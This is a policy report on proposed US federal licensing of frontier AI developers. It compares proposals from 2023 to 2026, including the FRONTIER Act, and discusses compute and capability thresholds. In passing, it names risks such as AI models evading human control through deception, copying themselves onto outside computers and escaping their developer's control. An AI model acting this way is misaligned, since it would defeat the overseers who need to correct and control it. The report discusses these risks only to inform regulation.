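# Federal licensing of frontier AI developers and the criteria a license would rest on

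## What a license is and what it can be conditioned on

A federal license for frontier AI developers would be permission from a US government agency that a company must have before it trains or releases the most capable AI models. As of October 2026, Congress has not created one. The idea has had prominent backers since 2023. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposed design for government approval of frontier AI, reports that the heads of OpenAI and the research organization RAND both spoke in favor of licensing in the Senate that year.

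Governments in the United States already license physicians, banks, vaccines and nuclear reactors, largely because a penalty cannot undo the harm done by a bad physician or an unsafe reactor. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, makes a similar case for AI. It argues that a license lets the government check for problems beforehand, whereas fines punish a breach after the fact. It proposes licensing only for the highest-risk AI work, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate.

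### The four parts of a license

A physician's license shows how licensing works. State law forbids practicing medicine without a license, which a board grants to applicants with the required schooling and exam results. Physicians must then meet ongoing requirements, such as continuing education, and the board can revoke their licenses.

A license for an AI developer would have the same four parts: a ban on acting without permission, criteria for granting it, continuing conditions, and a power to withdraw it. A criterion is a fact the applicant must establish before the agency grants the license, while a condition is a duty the holder must keep meeting afterwards.

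Biber and Ruhl's *The Permit Power Revisited* (2016) defines a permit by six elements: a statute delegates the power, an administrative agency exercises it, the agency has discretion, courts can review the decision, the decision affirmatively grants permission, and the act would otherwise be unlawful. Under this definition, anything with all six is a permit, whatever the statute calls it.

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets ground rules for federal agencies, defines "license" broadly to include any "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". The Act normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before withdrawing the license. The exceptions are willful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. If Congress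 called its AI permission a "certificate", the holder would still have this protection, unless the new statute provided otherwise.

Biber and Ruhl distinguish between specific permits and looser general permits. Under a specific permit, the law forbids the activity until the agency has examined the particular applicant and approved it. Under a general permit, the agency approves a whole class of activity in advance, and anyone in the class may go ahead unless the agency withdraws its approval. A specific permit gives the agency far more information and lets it fit the terms to the applicant. It also costs more, and because much of the cost is fixed, it burdens small firms most. Supporters of a license for frontier developers usually describe a specific permit.

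### Registration, certification, audit and liability

Registration, like licensing, bars people from working until they complete it, but it doesn't require them to show they are competent. In some states, a building contractor only has to give the government a name, an address and a list of services before starting work. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) uses contractors as its example and notes that registration in this sense requires no proof of training. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford. They write that a license typically involves serious review before it is granted, while registration is closer to ticking a box. Registration still has to be enforced, and they cite a study in which almost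 55 percent of sampled clinical trials broke the rules requiring sponsors to report results to a federal database.

Certification, by contrast, has criteria but no ban on practicing without it. A medical assistant can earn the title "Certified Medical Assistant" from a professional association, and employers may prefer those who have it, but assistants who lack it can do the same work. The Vermont code, in Justia's *2020 Vermont Statutes* (2020), prohibits people without a certification from using the title and people without a license from practicing.

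A scheme's label is an unreliable guide to how it works. A "certified nurse aide" needs the credential to work in a federally regulated nursing home, so the National Governors Association counts it as a license. The Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving its "registration." The type of scheme depends on whether anyone may lawfully act without the credential and whether the agency can refuse it on the merits.

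An audit checks someone's practices against a standard. The outside accountants who audit a listed company's books each year give an opinion, but the company does not need their permission to operate. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have required large AI developers to undergo audits twice a year by private bodies called independent verification organizations. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, noted that this was neither pre-market review nor licensing, because no federal agency could veto a model's release. In July, the draft's two lead sponsors introduced the Frontier Act, which would license the auditors rather than the developers. As WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". This resembles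 the power to suspend a license, although developers would not have needed the government's permission to start.

Liability applies only after harm occurs. A homeowner doesn't need an agency's approval to keep a rotten tree, but pays if it falls on a neighbor's car. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that this approach is inadequate and in some respects perverse for frontier AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to investigate and reduce risks beforehand. Either a license or a mandatory audit could allow such early action.

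### Frontier models, weights, compute and evaluations

Frontier AI models are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the program predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Further training shapes how the model responds to people. The finished weights are stored in files. Anyone with the files and enough computers can run the model, including a thief who has copied the files. Open-weight developers publish the files for anyone to download.

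A model trained on such broad material can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry. Researchers call it a foundation model because people can adapt it to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. They wrote "could" because many precautions have to be in place before anyone knows what a new model can do. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

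The usual stand-in for a model's capability is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train it. Training compute is attractive because an agency can estimate it before the model exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs use scarce resources that governments can track, and that "scaling laws", observed relationships between the size of a run and its outcome, roughly predict how capable the model will be. But as Guha and colleagues object, better algorithms can enable a smaller model to do what once took a large one, so a fixed compute threshold may become outdated quickly.

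A dangerous capability evaluation tests the model itself. Testers give it tasks that bear on a severe harm, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer network, and record how far it gets. In an early, informal example from 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT had students without scientific training spend an hour finding out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots supplied a good deal of relevant information, but Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Models have advanced too much since then for the episode to be a guide to present danger, but it illustrates why an evaluation has to establish both what the model did and how much this adds to what a person could do without it.

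A test result can also go out of date. Further training, better prompts or a connection to other software can raise a model's abilities after the test, so a model that a regulator found to be below a threshold may later exceed it.

### The company, the training run and the release

A licensing law could require a company to get permission before doing any frontier work, before a particular training run, or before releasing a particular model. A company license covers all of a developer's frontier work, while model approval is permission to train or release one particular model. Related terms in the literature are "approval regulation", used in *Certified Safe*, and "model licensing", whose legal weak points Mark and Scher (2025) examine in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*.

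Control at release most resembles drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after it passes the required tests. A draft Senate bill also targets release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want a federal power to block unsafe models. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why control at release may come too late. Before release, a thief can steal a model, and the developer's own staff and paid testers already use it. The company may also never sell some models, and instead use them to invent things that it then sells. Requiring permission before training would cover these cases, and it has precedents, though they are less common. For example, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, even if nobody plans to sell it.

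A footnote in the same paper notes that the government could license either the activity or the entity at either stage. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their argument is about whom to regulate, and one can accept it without supporting a license.

Developers update their models often, and an update can change how a model behaves. If the agency approves individual models, it has to decide which updates need a new application. Licensing the company avoids much of that work, but it allows the developer to train models that do not exist when the license is granted and so cannot have been tested.

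Policy documents often switch between licensing software and licensing firms. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, quotes its director on a possible need to license "AI software" and in the next sentence discusses how to license firms.

### Facts about the model and facts about the applicant

An applicant might have to prove facts about its model or about itself. Those about the model are mostly evaluation results, which show that it cannot do a certain dangerous thing or that it refuses to do it under pressure from skilled testers. For the applicant, the agency might ask whether the company can protect its model weights from theft. It might also run a fit-and-proper test, which checks the honesty, competence and financial soundness of those who own or run the company. Or it might require financial assurance, meaning insurance, a bond or reserved funds that show the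 company can pay for harm it causes.

Existing licenses depend on facts about both the product and the applicant. To license a vaccine, the Food and Drug Administration reviews studies of the vaccine and information about its manufacturer, and sometimes inspects the manufacturer. Anderljung and colleagues suggest basing a license to develop frontier AI mainly on facts about the applicant, such as adequate security against theft and a register of safety incidents, along with a risk assessment before each new training run.

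A testing requirement can be a condition on the applicant or on the model. If the company must run a testing program before every release, that is a condition on the applicant, and an inspector can confirm it from records and interviews without assessing any model. Requiring the model to score below a danger threshold is a condition on the model. As worded, the framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in 2023 would require developers to maintain programs for pre-deployment testing, which is a condition on the applicant and much weaker than requiring their models to pass the tests.

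Each group of criteria has a weakness. Guha and colleagues find that machine learning research has no agreed standard for measuring catastrophic risk, and they doubt that a regulator can write one test for a technology with no fixed use. Crash tests work because engineers know what a car crash looks like. Regulators are more used to assessing facts about the applicant, but an honest, solvent company with excellent security can still build a model that is dangerous to release.

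### The central question

An agency might be able to run a company license on facts about the applicant alone, or security, governance and financial assurance might each ultimately depend on evaluations of the model. The list of licensing criteria does not settle which is true, because a statute could leave evaluation results off that list and still rely on them in one of four other places.

1. Deciding who needs a license. A statute that covers every developer whose models have dangerous capabilities needs a test to find those developers. One that uses training compute or company revenue does not. There are odd hybrids: Guha and colleagues mention a draft bill of 2024 that would count a model as advanced if, among other possible signs, it scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

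2. Setting how strict the conditions are. Medical device law already sorts products by risk, with general controls for the lowest class and approval before sale for the highest. An AI license could have capability tiers, classes of models or developers that face stricter requirements because the models can do more. Evaluation results might then fix how strong the security must be, or how large the insurance policy.

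3. Proving that a condition is met. An auditor can verify from documents that a bond exists or that few employees have access to the weights. If the condition is that a model's safeguards hold up against people who try to get around them, somebody has to try.

4. Justifying withdrawal. The notice that the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires must set out "facts or conduct which may warrant the action". Lying to the agency would be conduct of that kind, and so would leaving the weights unguarded. The agency might instead point to a fact about a new model, for example that it can do something the agency did not foresee when it granted the license, and for that it would need evidence of what the model can do.

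## Federal licensing proposals since 2023

Since 2023, politicians, companies and researchers have proposed more than a dozen schemes for federal control over the most capable AI models. Most of the early ones would have required developers to apply for a license. The leading House bill in 2026 would instead license the private organizations that assess developers. Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026.

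### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony on how to regulate AI from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

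Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, and Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. The government would set safety standards based on dangerous capability evaluations, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit models against those standards.

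This plan uses evaluations twice, first to decide who needs a license and then to check whether a model complies. Altman acknowledged that the first use is difficult. He told the senators that a threshold based on training compute would be easiest to apply, while one based on capabilities, such as being able to help create new biological agents, would be harder to set but more accurate.

His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), is less definite. It proposes "licensing or registration requirements", which could mean anything from a full review to a filed form. Companies would have to test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Altman leaves the standards to "multi-stakeholder processes", in which a broad range of experts and organizations would write and update the evaluation requirements. He doesn't specify which test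 results would lead the agency to refuse a license.

Marcus asked for a safety review, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, before a product was released to roughly 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor AI systems after release and could recall them. His plan amounts to approval of particular products, triggered by the number of users. A developer that kept a model for its own staff would escape the review, however capable the model was.

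Montgomery took a different position, which IBM calls "precision regulation". As Hendrix records, she urged Congress to regulate specific uses of AI and not the technology. The uses with the greatest risk to people would face the strictest rules, and companies would have to test their systems for bias and other effects on the public. She did not think this required a new agency. Under IBM's approach, a company that used a model to screen job applicants might face heavy obligations, while the company that trained the model would not need permission to do so. This approach suits harms that come from a particular use, but it does little about the theft of a model's weights before the model is used.

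### Licenses for models, data centers and platforms

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which recommends separate licenses for developers of "highly capable" foundation models and for operators of the data centers that run them. A developer would notify the government before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test it before release. A data-center operator would have to show that its cybersecurity and physical security were adequate. An inspector could check much of what the data-center license requires by visiting the site, while the developer's license depends heavily on test results. Microsoft favored a new regulator and did not set a threshold for "highly capable."

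The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July 2023. It treats licensing as one tool in a system with three parts: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards. Licensing is one option for enforcement, and a supervisor with the power to fine developers is another.

The paper also sketches four standards that developers could start with:

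- Assess a model's risks thoroughly, using evaluations of its dangerous capabilities and of how well people can control it.
- Bring in outside experts to scrutinize the model.
- Follow standard protocols that match the way the model is released to the risk found.
- Keep watching after release, and respond to new information.

Although the paper's suggested license rests mainly on facts about the applicant, a licensee that followed these standards would still have to run evaluations and use the results in deciding how to release a model. The paper doesn't choose an agency, and it leaves the detailed standards to a process involving government, companies and outside experts.

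Three weeks later, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Graham had pressed the witnesses in May about an agency that could grant licenses and take them away. The bill would have created a commission to license the dominant online platforms, and the commission could have revoked a license for repeated and egregious lawbreaking. Its rules concerned matters such as competition and privacy. A frontier developer would have needed a license only if it also ran a dominant platform. For AI, the bill is mainly useful as an example of a company license that depends on the firm's conduct and requires no product test.

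### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that held the May hearing, released a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023. It covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The text from Blumenthal's office contains no threshold for compute, revenue or capability, so it would cover a small facial recognition firm as well as OpenAI.

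The framework would require these companies to register with an independent oversight body. Registration would involve more than a filing, because licensing would depend on developers maintaining programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could also audit companies that apply.

The framework sets no score that a model must reach. Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds that it gives substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack, and records the result. The developer has met the condition of having a testing program. The oversight body might still refuse the license on the ground that a company that finds a severe danger and releases the model anyway is not managing its risks. But to do this consistently, the body would have to write its own standard for how much danger is too much.

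The framework also leaves open whether a company needs the license before training or only before release, and what would justify revoking it. It is more specific about the oversight body, which would have strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff and keep a public database of models and serious incidents. State attorneys general might share in enforcement. Separately from the license, developers would have to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. These researchers could therefore discover a dangerous capability, but the framework does not connect their findings to the licensing decision.

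Several later proposals kept the idea of permission before release. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, circulated a model bill that required permits for riskier models, and Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues outlined a licensing scheme for models that could aid in attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Romney's group then introduced S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal shifted their focus to testing with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal evaluation program.

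### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed assessors

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties would have fallen on companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill on frontier models alone (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

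The bill sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release, including the results of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
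- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years. It must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization, or IVO, to assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

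The upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

One provision resembles a developer license. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement would contain little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system, but the provision gives the official no power to reject a developer for poor security or a dangerous model. In Biber and Ruhl's terms, the provision lacks two elements of a permit, because the agency has no discretion over the application and does not affirmatively grant permission.

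IVOs do need a license. To get one, an applicant must submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it will use to assess developers, how it will keep them up to date, how it will handle the deficiencies it finds, and its staff's technical qualifications. The under secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

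The bill considers mitigation acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from certain causes, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

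An IVO would have to judge, for example, whether a model's benefits to medical research were worth a small chance of it helping someone start an epidemic. The bill provides no formula or list of tests for this, so each IVO proposes its own methods and the under secretary decides whether they are good enough. Guha and colleagues' objection that there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk therefore still applies. The under secretary would have to decide which organizations know how to measure that risk, rather than measure it for each model before release.

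The under secretary must also revoke an IVO's license if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure came from the developer not carrying it out. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, a loss of independence, and advances in technology that make the IVO's methods obsolete. These provisions give IVOs a reason to be strict, but each developer retains its own IVO, so a reputation for leniency might attract more clients. The bill leaves it to the under secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules that could limit this incentive to be lenient.

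An IVO must report at least every six months to both the under secretary and the developer. An unfavorable report can recommend changes, but the developer can release a model without a favorable one. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could then temporarily suspend or restrict work on the model.

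Much of the system would depend on rules that the under secretary has 180 days to write. These would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the procedures for licensing IVOs, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new report. The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them, so Congress would have to pass new legislation to cover smaller models if better algorithms made them dangerous. The duty to retain an IVO would start one year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for clients, so a shortage of qualified applicants would delay the bill's most demanding requirement.

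Some critics doubt that private assessors are the right choice. Commenting on a different framework that also relies on them, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government team could assess the five or so frontier laboratories faster and more independently than a private industry that does not exist yet. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack the security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter most for tests involving weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous.

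### The proposals of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July version would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), which noted a week later that the bill text had not been released.

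The revision would also make developers report more kinds of safety incident. They would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning work in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, and submit it to audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting for these details and adds that Obernolte had not signed on. None of the reported changes would make developers apply for a license, but the self-improvement requirements would cover a risk that can arise inside a company long before it releases anything.

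On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require frontier laboratories to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Violators would face civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections.

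The announcement doesn't mention a license, name a regulator or give a threshold for coverage. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. Their approach is consistent with *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), in which the law firm Crowell & Moring reports that members of both parties support bills that would make developers set up a risk-based framework for building and releasing their models. Under such a law, a developer may start work without government permission, and the government steps in if the developer breaks the rules or an emergency arises.

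Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closer to model approval. He introduced it on November 10 with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it or a substantially modified version of it. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

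The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed sets a similar deadline for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. That center could not block a release, however. The institute concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish its work. If the agency had too few testers, models would be released without anyone having decided that they were safe. Under a conventional license, by contrast, an applicant has to wait until the agency decides. This prevents an understaffed agency from letting unreviewed models through, but a backlog can also delay safe ones.

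Other proposals would let the government stop a model without licensing its developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senators are also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

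### The proposals compared

In the table, "no license" means that a developer would not need an agency's approval to do frontier work, even if it had other duties or the government could intervene later.

| Proposal | Who would need permission or face duties | Responsible body | What they would have to show or do | Left to the agency or later rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (May 2023) | AI efforts above a capability threshold | New agency | License: meet safety standards built on capability tests, with independent audits | The threshold and the standards | Testimony |
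| Marcus (May 2023) | Makers of AI products for very wide release | New agency | Product approval: pass a safety review before release | What the review covers | Testimony |
| IBM (May 2023) | Companies using AI for high-risk purposes | No new agency | No license: assess and disclose effects | Which uses count as high-risk | Testimony |
| Microsoft blueprint (May 2023) | Developers of highly capable models; operators of their data centers | New regulator | Licenses: risk assessment and testing for models, security for data centers | Definition of "highly capable" | Company proposal |
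| Anderljung and colleagues (July 2023) | Developers doing the highest-risk frontier work | Not chosen | Possible license: mainly security, incident records and risk assessment | Detailed safety standards | Research proposal |
| Graham-Warren bill (July 2023) | Dominant online platforms | New commission | License: obey rules on competition, privacy and related matters | Detailed rules | Lapsed in January 2025 |
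| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | License: maintain four programs, with no passing score | Thresholds and grounds for refusal or withdrawal | Framework only |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Developers of riskier models | New agency | Permits, with stricter requirements for riskier models | Updates to the risk tiers | Never introduced |
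| Romney group's framework and S. 5616 (2024) | Developers of the largest frontier models | AI Safety Review Office, in the bill | Permission before release: safeguards against weapons and cyber risks | Detailed safeguards | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers of advanced models | Energy Department | No company license: take part in a testing program before release | Test methods | Introduced in the Senate |
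| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Commerce Department | No license: undergo outside assessment and report on safety | Licensing of assessors | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Frontier developers in three tiers; IVOs | Commerce Department | No developer license: file, report and undergo audits. IVOs need a license and must show independence and adequate methods | Minimum framework requirements and IVO rules | Introduced in the House |
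| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | Operators of systems costing over $100 million in computing to train and earning at least $500 million a year | Department of Homeland Security | No license: keep the ability to shut the system down and report incidents | Shutdown rules, due within 90 days | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, as in its June framework | Commerce Department | No license: test models, publish safety plans and undergo outside review | Registration of evaluators | Private draft |
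| Senate negotiators' draft (2026) | Developers of frontier models | Not settled | Government power to block unsafe models | Not settled | In negotiation |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Developers of covered foundation models | NSA reviews; Commerce Department writes the rules | Review before release: give access and carry out recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | Detailed regulations | In House committees |
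| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Frontier developers | Commerce Department | No developer license in the reported changes: more incident reporting, and audits of self-improvement | Not settled | Summary published; no bill text by November 26 |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026) | Frontier laboratories | Not announced | No license announced: adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside checks | Not announced | Outline |

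## Which developers need a license, and whether all face the same requirements

A licensing law has to define which companies must apply, either by their models or by their finances. Most of the recent American proposals and laws start with the model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, much as the state laws in California and New York do. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure. The texts differ on how large the company must be and whether a larger company should face stricter rules.

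### Training compute

A data center capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), the bill from Romney's group also known as S. 5616, would require data centers with at least that capacity to report to the government.

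CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives several reasons to use compute as a trigger for regulation. Compute correlates strongly with ability among models of a given type, and an agency can measure and verify it. The largest training runs also cost so much that a compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

The correlation holds only "for a given type of model", and developers introduce new types. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better at mathematics and coding than other frontier models. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that still beat many frontier models at those tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models of this kind also improve when they have more time to work on a question, which uses computing that a count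 of training compute leaves out. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that the older approach, in which developers improved models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training, was ending. Its end would undermine rules that assume it continues.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training gets more efficient and computing gets cheaper, even if models keep working in the same way. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need a license, but by 2028 a rival could match it with 5 × 10²⁵ and would not need one. Meanwhile, as the price of computing falls, more companies can afford to pass 10²⁶ with models well behind the frontier. The threshold then misses some dangerous models and covers many ordinary ones. The sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill that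 the governor vetoed in 2024, added a minimum training cost of $100 million. That helped exclude ordinary models but did not help cover dangerous ones below the threshold.

A statute could let an agency change which developers are covered. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the under secretary review the thresholds at least every two years in light of advances in algorithms, but only to decide whether to raise them. Under S. 5616, the commerce secretary could only recommend a new definition to Congress.

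There is also the matter of what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that developers used to spend about 99 percent of training compute on the first stage, whereas by 2025 observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. The FRONTIER Act counts both. It doesn't settle some other questions that they raise:

- Does the total include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute lost in a run that failed?
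- If a model keeps learning after release, when does training stop?
- If a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, does the law cover a cheap model built on that design?

An agency could answer all of these questions. Its answers would be technical, would affect developers financially, and would need frequent revision.

### Measured capability

A law could instead cover models according to what they can do. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an advocacy group, proposed tiers that use both methods. Its third tier pairs the 10²⁶ compute threshold with descriptions of dangerous models, such as those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Its second tier has no compute threshold and covers models that show early signs of danger, such as one that gives bioweapon instructions that are still too unreliable to use. Developers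 of second-tier models would have to register and accept government safety audits. An agency would have to test models itself or rely on developers' tests to identify those in this tier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the lack of an agreed way to measure danger is a problem here too, because a statute that begins with dangerous properties could not apply to anyone without such a measure. Some dangers may also arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine. Their most serious objection is that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The government could avoid this by testing every large model itself, but it would then need some other trigger, probably compute, to decide which models to test.

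A relative standard avoids fixed numbers. The Center for American Progress quotes a 2026 federal definition covering models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If an agency takes "today's" to mean the date it applies the definition, the standard keeps up with the frontier without amendment. But someone still has to rank the models, and a dangerous model could fall outside the standard once others overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous.

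### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the trigger should be a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method.

They also argue that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A thief might steal a valuable training method, or an insider might sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might have a very capable autonomous model that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a much weaker model that does. Rules written for each model separately might not cover the risk of someone connecting the two.

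They think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, since its models keep running on its systems and it keeps changing them. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which is one reason regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later.

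Regulating the company also reduces arguments over which updates count as new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found. The developer would also report separately when it makes a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

They consider the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act already adds a developer's affiliates to its totals.

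The other objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to small companies well behind the frontier. They concede that regulating large developers might not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer for smaller ones. This is a considerable gap for a licensing law. A spending trigger would cover the companies most likely to create a new danger, but would do little about a small company that cheaply reproduced the same capability two years later.

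### Revenue, research spending and valuation

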